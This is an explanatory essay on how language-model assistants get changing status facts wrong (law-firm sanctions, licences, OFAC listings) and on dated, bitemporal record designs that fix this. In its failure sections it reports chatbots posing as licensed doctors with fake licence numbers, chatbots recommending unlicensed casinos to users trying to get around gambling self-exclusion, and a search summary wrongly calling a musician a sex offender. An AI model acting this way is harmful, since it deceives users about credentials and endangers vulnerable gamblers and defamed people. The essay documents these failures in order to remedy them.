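# Licences, registrations and sanctions: how language models should handle status facts that change

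## What a status fact is and how assistants get one wrong

A status fact is a statement that a person, firm or thing has, or does not have, a standing that an authority grants or imposes. "This firm has a licence to practise law" and "this person is under sanctions" are both status facts. People now ask about these facts using assistants built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Some then act on the answer, for instance by paying a deposit to the firm. But the authority can reverse its decision on any day, and the model does not change when that happens.

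In September 2026 the charity Blind Justice UK drew attention to the problem with a report called "AI's Blind Spot". *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026) describes how the charity's founder, Edward Romain, asked three chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, for the top conveyancing solicitors in Doncaster (conveyancing is the legal work of transferring property). All three gave the top spot to a firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had penalised. When he asked about Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the SRA had forced to close seven months earlier. When he asked whether a particular firm in Norwich was a good choice, none of the chatbots mentioned that it had been fined for failing to replace client money.

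The chatbots gave disciplinary information when Romain asked for it specifically, but people looking for a solicitor do not usually ask for it. Otherwise, the chatbots referred to Google listings and review sites, not regulatory decisions. They mentioned the SRA mainly in connection with the "SRA-regulated" badge, which review sites use as a mark of standing.

This was a very small test. Three questions to three chatbots give at most nine answers if Romain asked each question once, and So does not explain how Romain chose the towns. If he started from firms he knew the SRA had disciplined, which would be a sensible way to look for the fault, his results show that the fault occurs but not how often. Today's Conveyancer describes a much larger exercise, in which the law-firm brand QualitySolicitors ran over 700 manual tests with 14 prompts, but it was meant to find out how AI platforms recommend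 law firms, to help firms that want to appear in the answers. The number of people exposed to such answers is easier to estimate. In a survey cited by So, the think tank Justice and the Administrative Fairness Lab asked more than 1,400 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 16 per cent had gone to an AI chatbot for legal help, information or advice.

### How status facts differ from other changing facts

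A status fact differs from other facts that change, such as a town's population or a share price, because an issuing authority's decision makes it true. The authority may be a regulator, court, ministry or registrar. Legal Futures' *SRA shuts down three immigrations firms caught in Daily Mail sting* reports an older English case in which the SRA closed three law firms, and suspended their principals' practising certificates, after a newspaper handed over its undercover reporters' recordings. Anyone who heard the recordings beforehand had good reason to avoid the firms, but the firms were open until the SRA acted. A model therefore cannot settle a firm's status from evidence about how the firm behaves or how much its clients like it, however much of that evidence it has read. This partly helps people building assistants, because a correct answer exists and an identifiable body has it.

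A status fact also changes on an exact date. A statement that a firm has a licence becomes wrong as soon as the regulator withdraws it, whereas last year's population figure is still roughly right this year.

A status can return to an earlier value, unlike a software version number, which only goes up. The *Law Society Gazette*, the trade paper for solicitors in England and Wales, reported that a solicitor was reinstated to the roll 22 years after being struck off, or losing the right to practise (the report is listed under *All Regulation and compliance articles*). A system would get her status wrong if it treated striking-off as final or assumed that an old value could never become current again.

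A missing entry can also establish a status, but only if the register is complete. A firm missing from a complete list of licence holders has no licence, and a person missing from a complete list of sanctioned people is not under sanctions. Whether "no entry found" is good or bad news therefore depends on the list. In ordinary prose, the lack of any mention of a firm means very little. Registers also leave things out. The SRA, for instance, unpublishes regulatory decisions after three years.

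A wrong answer does harm whether it is too favourable or too unfavourable. A client who hears that a closed firm is open may send it the money for a house. A solicitor whom a search engine falsely describes as struck off may lose clients and never find out why. An assistant cannot avoid doing harm by leaning towards either answer, because the two mistakes harm different people.

### Memory, cutoff, retrieval and register

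An assistant can draw an answer from two sources, the first of which is the model itself. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts its training text well. The developer then fixes those weights, so what the text implied about a firm stays as it was when the developer collected it. Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. The stated cutoff is the date when the developer says the training data end. If a regulator closes a firm after that date, the parametric memory cannot include the closure, and the model may go on describing the firm as open as fluently as before.

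The other place is a document that the system fetches when the user asks. In this process, called retrieval, software searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Retrieval can supply facts from after the cutoff, but only facts as recent as the fetched page. The chatbots in Romain's test referred to online listings and review sites, so at least some of their material probably came from retrieval. A favourable review can stay online long after the firm has closed. The Maidenhead error may therefore have come from outdated training data or from an old page fetched for that answer, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

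The best page to fetch is usually the register, the official list where an issuing authority publishes statuses. Finding it can take some knowledge. In Ireland, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Check a Solicitor's Record*, the Law Society has a statutory duty to keep a register of all orders from two disciplinary tribunals and the High Court that contain findings of misconduct against solicitors. But since October 2019, the Legal Services Regulatory Authority has had the duty to publish such findings on its website.

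### Four kinds of failure

Wrong answers about status look similar to the user but have different causes, so a fix for one may not work for another.

A stale answer was once true but no longer is when the question is asked. The plainest example is the closed firm in Maidenhead, which was still open seven months before the recommendation. A model's training cutoff may not explain every such error. In *Fluent but wrong*, a check of AI answers on Irish personal injury law, Lalloo found that one tool relied on the Fatal Injuries Act 1956, which the Irish parliament repealed in 1961. Whether an Act is in force is also a status fact, and this one changed decades before anyone trained a language model, so news of the repeal must have been available before any model's cutoff. Lalloo also found references to the Personal Injuries Assessment Board, whose statutory name changed to the Personal Injuries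 Resolution Board on 14 December 2023. A newer model may well get the Board's name right. The error about the 1956 Act is harder to fix, because the training text presumably contains both the old position and the new one, and adding more recent data does not remove the old.

An invented status was never true. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, describes a test for which the news organisation Spotlight PA identified ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made character, or typed in a description that would generate a doctor, then presented hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. On five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI), the character claimed to be licensed to practise medicine in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number when prompted. The test copied the method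 of the state investigation that led to a lawsuit against another role-playing site, Character.AI, in May 2026. A false licence number is a key part of the state's argument in that case.

The licence number weakens the fair objection that a user who asks for a fictional doctor should expect fiction. It appears to identify an entry in a real register, and a reader with real symptoms cannot tell from the conversation that it is false. Retraining the model on more recent text would not fix this, because the fictional doctor never had a correct number. Checking the number against the state's register would immediately show that it is false.

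An assistant can also get a status fact wrong by leaving it out, even when every sentence in its answer is accurate. The firm in Norwich existed, and nothing in So's account suggests that the chatbots misdescribed it, but they omitted the fine. The "SRA-regulated" badge on the review sites probably made this worse. It means that the firm comes under the regulator's authority, and such a firm can still have a disciplinary record. The chatbots could supply disciplinary facts on request, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the omission. How much an assistant should volunteer is a matter of wording and judgement, and some fines will be too old or too slight to matter to a house buyer. But a fine over client money is relevant when someone asks whether a firm is a good choice.

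Blind Justice UK places only part of the blame on chatbots. The charity reportedly wants the SRA to release its sanctions as open, machine-readable data and stop taking them down after three years. It also wants review sites to add SRA decisions to their profiles, and AI developers to make chatbots check the SRA's register and tell users if a firm has been penalised or shut down. This last change would address both the Maidenhead and Norwich errors, provided that the register held both facts.

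The remaining failure is to attach one entity's status to another. Two people can share a name, and a firm can trade under several. The Canadian fiddle player Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million over a summary from AI Overview, the feature that places machine-written text above Google's search results. The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google after AI Overview wrongly claimed he was a sex offender* reports that he alleges defamation. According to Search Engine Journal's account of his claim, which no court has yet tested, the summary placed him on the national sex offender registry and listed convictions for luring a child online, sexual assault and an assault that caused bodily harm. MacIsaac says he found out about it in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation raised it with him and called off a concert he was due to give. It has since made a public apology.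 Gadget Review attributes the error to an algorithm that could not tell two people apart. If that is right, an up-to-date copy of the registry would not have been enough. The system would also have needed a way to check whose entry it was reading, such as a date of birth or, for a firm, a registration number.

Some errors are hard to sort this way. In 2025 the Law Society of Ireland tested AI Overview by asking for the last five solicitors struck off the roll. According to the Irish Law Society Gazette's *Law Society's concerns over Google's AI tool* (2025), four of the five people listed had never been struck off. The system might have made up the strikings-off or confused the four with other solicitors, and the published result fits both explanations. The answer also wrongly cited the Law Society's website as its source, so a citation to an official body doesn't prove that the system consulted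 it. Anyone investigating such an error needs the record of what the system fetched.

### When the user asks for an unlicensed operator

An assistant can also send people to unlicensed businesses without getting their status wrong. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes an investigation by the journalists' organisation Investigate Europe. Over two weeks, its reporters prompted seven chatbots in national languages in ten European countries. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites that had no licence in Europe.

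That result only partly measures errors about status, because some of the prompts asked for casinos outside self-exclusion schemes. These schemes, such as Gamstop in the United Kingdom, let people block their own access to all legal online gambling. Locally regulated operators must take part, so a request for the "top 10 online casinos not on Gamstop in the UK" is in effect a request for operators without a British licence. All seven chatbots responded with sites that could get round the scheme, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, even presented "fewer regulatory restrictions" as an advantage. Such answers describe the operators' regulatory status more or less correctly. The fault is that they help a person who may be trying to stop gambling find a way back in, and more current data would only make the list more accurate.

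Other prompts asked for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts. In Greece, ChatGPT answered one of these with ten casinos, all of which Investigate Europe found on the Greek regulator's blacklist. The user had shown no wish to avoid regulation. As in the Doncaster case, the assistant recommended businesses without mentioning what the authority had decided about them. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, told the reporters that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages, which models absorb in training. This could plausibly explain the answers to both kinds of prompt, but the investigation did not test it. The three-quarters figure combines both kinds, so it does not measure how often chatbots are wrong or out of date about licences.

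Many of the recommended casinos were registered in Curaçao or Anjouan, islands beyond the reach of European regulators. Saying "this casino is registered" can therefore be true but still mislead a player in Spain, who needs to know whether the Spanish authority has licensed it. A status fact is incomplete unless it names the authority and the territory.

Claude was the chatbot most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. Microsoft's Copilot listed ten casinos without identity checks in France, but added that it did not encourage their use and warned of fraud. OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had given factual information and lawful alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the Greek list. A developer can find out which fault a system has by putting the regulator's current list into the model's input and repeating the prompt. If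 the unlicensed names disappear, the system lacked the status or had failed to look it up. If they stay, the developer has to change how the assistant uses a status it already has.

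## Recording a status with its dates

An assistant that checks a regulator's list needs to store what it finds. A yes-or-no field for whether a firm has a licence cannot correctly record an ordinary series of events, though it is the obvious choice.

Harlow and Pike is an invented law firm in England. The SRA authorised it on 1 February 2019, suspended it on 3 March 2026 and reinstated it on 1 June 2026. On 1 December 2026 a user asks an assistant whether the firm may practise, and the right answer is yes. The assistant's model has a stated cutoff of January 2026, so its memory can include the original authorisation but not the suspension. If the assistant answers from memory, it will be right by luck, because it has missed both the suspension and the reinstatement that reversed it. If it searches the web and finds an April 2026 news page about the suspension, it will have newer information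 but will probably give the wrong answer. A test that marked only the final answer would therefore favour answering from memory over searching.

A yes/no field would change to "no" in March and back to "yes" in June, leaving no trace of the three months in between. A client who paid the firm a deposit in April could not use the field to find out later whether the firm was allowed to act at the time. A "no" also covers too many situations. A suspended firm may well return, a firm whose licence has lapsed may simply have retired, and a firm the system failed to find may be in good standing. Because the field has no date, someone reading a "no" in December can't tell whether it was recorded in April or the day before.

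Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared six ways of storing facts for an assistant. One had a language model rewrite the stored facts whenever new evidence arrived, and it answered 42 per cent of questions about the past correctly. The five that kept the old records scored between 95 and 100 per cent.

### What the record holds

A better design keeps one record for each period during which a status held. The record begins with an entity identifier, such as the firm's number on the register, because a name alone can point to the wrong firm. It also includes the issuing authority, the legal basis (the law under which the authority acted) and the scope (the territory and activities the decision covers). The status value comes from a short fixed list: active, suspended, lapsed (its term ran out), revoked (the authority withdrew it) or delisted (the authority took the name off a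 list). "Active" means only that the standing is in force, so it is favourable for a licence but not for a sanction.

The record also needs three kinds of date. Valid time is the period during which the status holds. Record time is when the status was entered in a database or register. The observation date is the day the system last saw a source that states the status. The record's last field identifies that source so somebody can check it.

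The legal basis matters in the case of Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many people's payments together, making it hard to trace who paid whom. On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, listed it under Executive Order 13694, on malicious cyber activity. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the listing blocked the service's property in the United States or in the hands of US persons, and prohibited US persons from dealing in that property without a licence or exemption.

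Three months later, OFAC delisted Tornado Cash and simultaneously relisted it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022) announced the new listing on 8 November. The listing was based on the same cyber order and also on Executive Order 13722, which concerns North Korea. A yes/no field would have shown no change that day. A store with a field for the legal basis would have closed one record and opened another, so a bank could still look up which order applied to a payment made that October.

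OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. In its notice, OFAC (2025) named both orders and said that neither still applied to the service. It also changed the entry for Roman Semenov, one of the service's founders, which had cited both the cyber and the North Korea programmes. OFAC removed the cyber programme but kept him under sanctions through the North Korea one, so a system that stored only "sanctioned: yes" would have missed this change too.

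The lawsuit over the sanctions continued after they were lifted. On the day of the delisting, the U.S. Department of Justice told a federal court in Texas in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. The users who had sued objected three days later, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. The judge then found the government's actions unlawful and barred it from enforcing the designation, as MLex reported on 28 April in *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). The judgment changed the answer to whether OFAC had acted lawfully in listing Tornado Cash, but not the dates on which it had been on the list. A record should therefore keep a court's finding separate from the status and give the finding its own date.

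An organisation can also have two statuses of the same kind at once. In 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

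The August and September rulings don't contradict each other, because they concern different decisions under different laws. A reader who saw only the August ruling could conclude that Anthropic was free of the designation, and one who saw only the September ruling could conclude that the courts had approved it. An assistant that retrieved both might see a contradiction and pick the newer one. Two records, each with its own legal basis and court history, keep the decisions separate.

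### Keeping valid time and record time apart

The Tornado Cash delisting took effect on 21 March 2025, but the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, was not due to publish the notice until 26 March. A database that copied its entries from the journal would have shown the service as sanctioned for five days after the sanctions ended. In that database, the valid time of the sanctions ends on 21 March and the record time of the delisting is 26 March.

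Database designers have long kept the two apart. Richard Snodgrass and a co-author, Ahn, set out the distinction in a 1985 taxonomy, and the 2011 standard for the database language SQL included it, as Yadav recounts in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026). A store that keeps both times is called bitemporal. (Database texts usually say "transaction time" for record time.)

Suppose that a bitemporal database enters each SRA decision about Harlow and Pike two days late. By December 2026 it would hold these rows:

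| Status | Valid from | Valid until | In database from | In database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1 Feb 2019 | open | 3 Feb 2019 | 5 Mar 2026 |
| Active | 1 Feb 2019 | 3 Mar 2026 | 5 Mar 2026 | present |
| Suspended | 3 Mar 2026 | open | 5 Mar 2026 | 3 Jun 2026 |
| Suspended | 3 Mar 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 3 Jun 2026 | present |
| Active | 1 Jun 2026 | open | 3 Jun 2026 | present |

The database never deletes anything. The suspension took effect on 3 March but reached the database on 5 March. The database then stopped using the row that showed the firm as active with no end date, and added one row showing it as active until 3 March and another showing it as suspended from 3 March. Each interval includes its start date and excludes its end date, so 3 March counts only as a day of suspension.

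A lookup needs two dates: v, the day the question is about, and r, the date of the database version to use. The right row is the one whose valid time includes v and whose record time includes r. Suppose a client asked on 4 March 2026 whether the firm could act that day. With both dates set to 4 March, the lookup returns "active", which was the status in the database that day but was no longer true. With v still at 4 March and r changed to 1 December, it returns "suspended". Someone investigating a complaint can see from the two results that the assistant reported its data accurately and that the two-day delay caused the error. With only one date per row, the investigator could not tell whether the error came from the delay or from the assistant misreading its data.

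In the table, "open" means that the database has no end date for the status, not that the status holds today. If the system had last looked at the register on 20 May 2026, its row for the suspension would still be open in December, six months after the SRA had lifted the suspension. The observation date keeps readers from taking the suspension as current, because the row then supports only the statement that the firm was suspended as of 20 May. Such a statement loses its value sooner when statuses of that kind change often.

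### When an old value comes back

An assistant that records statuses from web pages often gets no clear notice that a status has changed. It reads a page that gives one value and later a page that gives another. Replacing a recorded value with a newer one is called supersession, and a system needs a rule for when to do it.

Similarity of wording is an unreliable way to tell whether a new statement repeats an old one or contradicts it. Yadav tested this on 98 pairs of statements, using a standard numerical measure of how similar two texts are. Statements that contradicted the original scored 0.812 on average, while those that repeated it in other words scored 0.800. A contradiction can score higher because changing "authorised" to "suspended" alters only one word, whereas a paraphrase may alter the whole sentence. No cut-off identified duplicates with more than 67 per cent precision.

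Yadav's own system, MemStrata, breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Harlow and Pike", "authorisation status" and "active", and ignores its wording. When a statement arrives with the same subject and relation but a different value, the system closes the old row and opens a new one. On four small sets of changing software facts, MemStrata answered 95 to 100 per cent of questions correctly, against 20 to 47 per cent for plain retrieval. The gain came from removing old values before they reached the model.

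But this rule assumes that the facts changed in the order in which the statements arrived, so it uses record time as if it were valid time. This works until an old statement turns up again, as happens on the web in old reviews and directories. A second paper, *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), proves that no rule can fix this if it uses only the values and the order in which they arrived.

For the proof, let k stand for the authorisation status of Harlow and Pike, A for "active" and B for "suspended". The system receives A at time t₁, B at t₂ and A again at t₃.

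1. In one possible history, the regulator suspends the firm at t₂ and does nothing further. At t₃ the system opens an old directory page that still lists the firm as active. The correct current value is B.
2. In another possible history, the regulator suspends the firm at t₂ and reinstates it at t₃, and the system reads the new register entry. The correct current value is A.
3. The rule receives the same input in both histories: (k, A, t₁), (k, B, t₂), (k, A, t₃).
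4. A deterministic rule always gives the same output for the same input, so it returns the same value in both histories.
5. That value cannot be both A and B, so the rule is wrong in at least one of them.

Randomizing the rule does not help. If it returns A with probability p, it is right with probability p after a reinstatement and at most 1 − p after a re-read, so raising p to improve the first case lowers the limit on the second. A more capable model would not help either, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two histories apart.

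The rule needs more information to resolve this, and for status facts that information often exists. A page that lists the firm as "authorised since 1 February 2019" repeats an old value. A register entry that reads "reinstated on 1 June 2026" records a new decision, with its own valid time. Yadav warns that a system cannot accept every text labelled as a correction, since an obsolete or malicious page could then promote its own content. The system must identify which sources have the authority to announce a change, which for a licence means the issuing authority's register. If a system has neither a decision date nor an authoritative source, it can report the status as unknown, or it can follow a policy that will produce some errors.

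Yadav measured the size of the problem on 130 changes taken from fixes to open-source software, each of which replaced one value with another. The test loaded all 130 old statements into a shared store, then all 130 new ones, and asked for each current value. For the re-read, it loaded the old statements once more, word for word, although the new values were still correct. The share of correct answers was as follows:

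| Method | Ordinary change | After the re-read |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Retrieval sorted by recency | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| MemStrata's rule | 98.5% | 10.8% |
| The same rule with a guard | not reported | 97.7% |

MemStrata's rule went from far better than plain retrieval to far worse because it treated each repeated statement as a new change and retired the correct value. A simple guard that stops the system from making a retired value current again repaired nearly all the damage, but only because no old value in this test had really returned. After a genuine reinstatement, the guard would keep the wrong value. Yadav infers this from how the guard works and did not measure it.

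The guard would block Harlow and Pike's return to "active" on 1 June, leaving a lawfully operating firm wrongly recorded as suspended. A store of licences has to allow for reinstatement, whatever the merits of such a guard in software.

Yadav's company sells memory software of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in these results. A model with 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, gave the answers, and an even smaller one from the same family marked them. Yadav ran each test once, and tried the guard on the same cases that had exposed the failure. These limitations don't affect the proof, but they mean the exact percentages deserve little weight. The fall after the re-read is easier to trust, because the store had discarded the correct value before the model began to answer, and a stronger model would have received the same wrong value.

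### Whether to show the model past values

Since the store keeps old values, a developer might include them in the model's context, in the form "was suspended, is now active". Yadav found that this lowered accuracy on the same 130 questions from 95.4 to 84.6 per cent. The share of answers that contained the old value without the current one rose from 0.8 to 14.6 per cent.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), who had no stake in Yadav's product, found the same effect in a tighter experiment, reported in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. In one condition, the four included the latest statement about the question and three unrelated ones. In the other, an obsolete statement about the question replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition.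 In the second, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters fell to 44.6 per cent and Qwen3 with 14 billion fell to 87.8 per cent. In all 50 errors, the models gave the obsolete value.

The larger and newer model was much less misled by old values, so the strongest models of late 2026 may lose little accuracy. The test facts were also odd, because the obsolete value often agreed with what the model had learned in training. For example, the latest statement might name Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the obsolete value was Beaumarchais. A model will have weaker memories of a small law firm, so the old value will probably mislead it less. Still, there is little reason to risk including old values when a user asks only for the current status. Adding dates to them may not prevent mistakes, because models can also misread the dates printed beside a value.

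Yadav recommends separate views of the store, one for current values and one for history. A status assistant should not separate them so strictly that it leaves out relevant history. If a house buyer asks whether Harlow and Pike is a good choice, a suspension that ended six months ago is highly relevant, and hiding it would repeat the omission of the fine in the Norwich case. One solution is to pass the current status as the answer to "may this firm practise?" and past decisions as a separate disciplinary history, so that neither replaces the other in the reply. Neither experiment tested that arrangement.

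### Searching only the facts in force

A system that stores thousands of records has to select a few to show the model. *NUGGETINDEX* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) describes a system that uses the dates to do this. It splits documents into single facts and gives each one a validity interval, a link to its evidence and a state: active, deprecated if the fact has been superseded, or contested if sources disagree. For each question, the system discards deprecated facts and those whose interval does not cover the time in question, then ranks the rest by relevance. For a question about 1 December 2026, it would discard the suspension of Harlow and Pike before the model saw any records.

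Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this on questions about facts from Wikipedia that change over time. Compared with ordinary passage retrieval, the share of retrieved facts that were valid at the time in question rose from 84.0 to 93.1 per cent, and the share of answers with facts from incompatible periods fell from 16.1 to 7.2 per cent. They write in one place that there was no loss of recall, the share of relevant facts that the system finds, but their results table shows that it fell from 49.7 to 34.3 per cent. The filter therefore makes retrieval more accurate but finds fewer relevant facts, so an assistant has to treat an empty result as "not found" instead of "not licensed".

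Filtering by page date takes less work but did much worse. When the system kept only pages dated within 180 days of the time in question, recall fell to 0.2 per cent. A fact can remain true for years after someone writes it down. By the end of 2019, such a filter would have discarded a page about Harlow and Pike's authorisation from earlier that year, although the firm remained authorised without interruption for more than six years afterwards.

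NuggetIndex is weakest at finding end dates. It looks for dates in the text and leaves a fact's interval open if it finds no end date. In a test, it detected only two thirds of the end dates, though those it found were 95.5 per cent accurate. When it misses an end date, it keeps treating the expired fact as current indefinitely. A register that publishes the date of each decision would remove most of this difficulty, because the system could copy the date instead of inferring it from prose.

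Two of the system's other rules would need to change for status facts. NuggetIndex requires at least two independent sources before a newer value can displace an older one. This protects it from a single mistaken page, but a register is a single source and is right about its own decisions. If the SRA suspended a firm and only the register reported it, the firm's status would at best become contested. The other rule treats a fact as ended when the statement of it disappears from a newer version of a page. An SRA decision still in force would therefore seem to end when the SRA took its notice down after three years.

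### Changes that follow from other changes

Sometimes a status changes and no page mentions it. A local newspaper may report that two law firms have merged without adding that one of them has given up its authorisation. A store that is updated only when a page mentions the authorisation will keep showing it as active.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes, using 400 everyday scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 per cent of the test questions correctly. When asked directly whether the old fact still held, it was right 92 per cent of the time if the new information concerned the same attribute, such as a new flat in another city, and 69 per cent of the time if a change in one attribute affected another,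 as with the leg and the bicycle.

The model's scores fell sharply, to 30 and 14 per cent, when the question took the old fact for granted. People often ask about firms this way. A user who asks "How do I send my deposit to this firm?" assumes that the firm is open and has no reason to ask whether it is. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so newer models may do better, but the gap between direct questions and those that assume the old fact is wide enough that developers should test for it.

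Chao and colleagues also examined where the failure arose in LightMem, a memory system they tested. When new information came in, the system retrieved the old fact that it affected in about 60 per cent of cases, but marked only 3.3 per cent of those old facts for updating and left the rest stored alongside the new information. Their own prototype, CUPMem, checks for conflicts when information arrives. It searches for stored facts that the new information might affect, including facts about other attributes, and keeps, replaces or retires each one or marks it as unknown. With the older GPT-4o-mini as its model, CUPMem scored 68.0 per cent, against 8.7 per cent for the same model alone.

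CUPMem relies on a language model to work out what depends on what. In law, these dependencies are often already written down, and a developer can store them as links between records. PACMI, a system built by Wang and colleagues, follows such links. When new evidence replaces a fact, PACMI marks the fact as superseded. It then marks any claim based on that fact as needing verification, and marks any decision based on that claim as being of historical interest only. It also checks whether a question assumes a superseded fact and, if so, gives the model the correction.

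On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing system made 29. The comparison favours PACMI, because Wang and colleagues supplied its links by hand and most of the competing systems had no equivalent. Most of the benefit came from checking the question's assumptions. Without that check, errors on the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact rose from 3 to 50. When Wang and colleagues instead stopped the system from passing changes along links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.0574). Each case contained just six stored facts, and the model could usually see most of them, so the links had little opportunity to affect the results. They might matter more in a store with a million firms, but nobody has shown that.

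For licences, "needs verification" is the most useful of these labels. News of a merger is a good reason to suspect that an authorisation has ended, but only the regulator can end it. So the system should flag the record and check the register, rather than write "revoked" based on a newspaper report.

Sanctions are different because the law itself can extend a status from one entity to another. Under the rule in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Tornado Cash announcement, if blocked persons own 50 per cent or more of an entity, that entity is blocked too. A company can therefore come under sanctions on the day a listed person buys half its shares, without a new decision by OFAC or its own entry on the list. An assistant that searched the list for the company's name would find nothing and could wrongly clear it. To catch such cases, the store needs dated ownership records.

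However, a change to one record in the store does not always apply to the records linked to it. When OFAC delisted Tornado Cash, its founder Semenov stayed on the list, so a system that also marked him as delisted would have been wrong. The PACMI benchmark could not reveal this kind of error because it contained no linked facts that should have stayed the same. Developers should therefore define each link by the legal rule behind it, such as the 50 per cent rule, and should not pass a status between two records merely because they are related.

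## Estimating whether a status has changed and deciding when to check

An observation date records when an assistant last saw a status, but not how long the assistant can rely on it. AI researchers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they wrote programs to plan robots' work. A program might detect a truck at a loading dock and have to decide half an hour later, without looking again, whether to send a robot to load it. Researchers call a fact's tendency to stay true its persistence.

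Most planning programs in the late 1980s assumed that a fact stays true until something makes it false. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, illustrated the problem with this assumption using a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The newspaper will probably be gone by the next ride, but the commuter cannot predict who will take it or when. A program that made this assumption would keep treating the newspaper as present until it could infer a specific event that removed it. A language model has the same difficulty with a law firm that closed after the model's training cutoff.

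Dean and Kanazawa replaced the single rule with a survivor function for each kind of fact. This function gives the probability that a fact is still true, based on the time since someone last saw it to be true. In one of their examples, the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5 per cent every 15 minutes, so it is 81 per cent after an hour and 54 per cent after three.

A program can learn the function from records of how long earlier cases lasted, without knowing why they ended. With n cases, the probability starts at 1 and drops by 1/n at the length of each case. If five past suspensions lasted one, two, three, six and twelve months, the chance that a new one is still in force after four months is two in five. *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1988) describes such statistics as easy to obtain, and a register that publishes the start and end of each status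 supplies them directly.

### The chance that a status has changed

The simplest survivor function assumes that changes come at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. Let λ be the change rate, or the expected number of changes per year, and let t be the number of years since the observation date. Divide t into n short slices. The chance of a change in one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of at least one change is therefore:

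1 − e^(−λt)

If a status changes once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), the chance that it has changed at least once is 9.5 per cent after one year and 39 per cent after five.

Driankov and Lang (1993), in *Possibilistic decreasing persistence*, objected to the long-run implications of exponential decay. If it is raining now, e^(−λt) puts the probability of rain at a distant date near zero, as though rain could never return. Licences raise the same problem, because a regulator can reinstate a firm.

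A second rate fixes this. Let λ now be the rate at which active firms lose their status, μ the rate at which inactive firms regain it, and p(t) the probability that a firm is active at time t. Active firms leave at rate λ and inactive ones return at rate μ, so p changes at the rate −λp + μ(1 − p). For a firm last seen active, p starts at 1, and the solution is:

p(t) = μ/(λ+μ) + (λ/(λ+μ)) e^(−(λ+μ)t)

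The first term is the long-run share of time that such firms are active. The second is the remaining effect of the original observation, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. For a firm last seen inactive, p starts at 0 and the solution is (μ/(λ+μ))(1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that for firms like Harlow and Pike λ is 0.02, so that one active firm in fifty loses its status each year, and μ is 1, so that a suspension lasts a year on average. An assistant that knows only that the firm was active at the end of January 2026 can be 98.9 per cent sure that it is active on 1 December. If the assistant has instead read a news page of 1 April about the suspension, it should put the chance that the firm is active again by then at 48 per cent, so it can't tell from the page whether the firm is still suspended.

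Driankov and Lang had considered adding a long-run probability of this kind but thought it was still not enough, because it does not express growing ignorance. A probability of 0.5 can come from good statistics or from knowing nothing. They instead give each statement two degrees of certainty between 0 and 1, one for the statement and one for its denial, and both can be zero. In their example, a driver sees a free parking space at 10 am. The certainty that it is free falls steadily and might reach zero after one hour by day or four hours by night. By then the driver has no grounds for thinking the space is either free or taken.

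This fits an assistant that has an old status and no idea how often such statuses change. The assistant should treat the status as unknown. But it can't use certainty degrees to work out whether a check is worthwhile, because that calculation needs a probability. A developer who has statistics from the register should use them.

Driankov and Lang also deal with the gap between two sightings. If a driver sees the space free at 10.00 and again at 10.30, certainty is lowest somewhere between the two. Harlow and Pike's suspension fell in such a gap. A system that saw the firm active in January and in December, and assumed it had been active throughout, would wrongly tell a client that the firm could act in April.

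### Change rates from official figures

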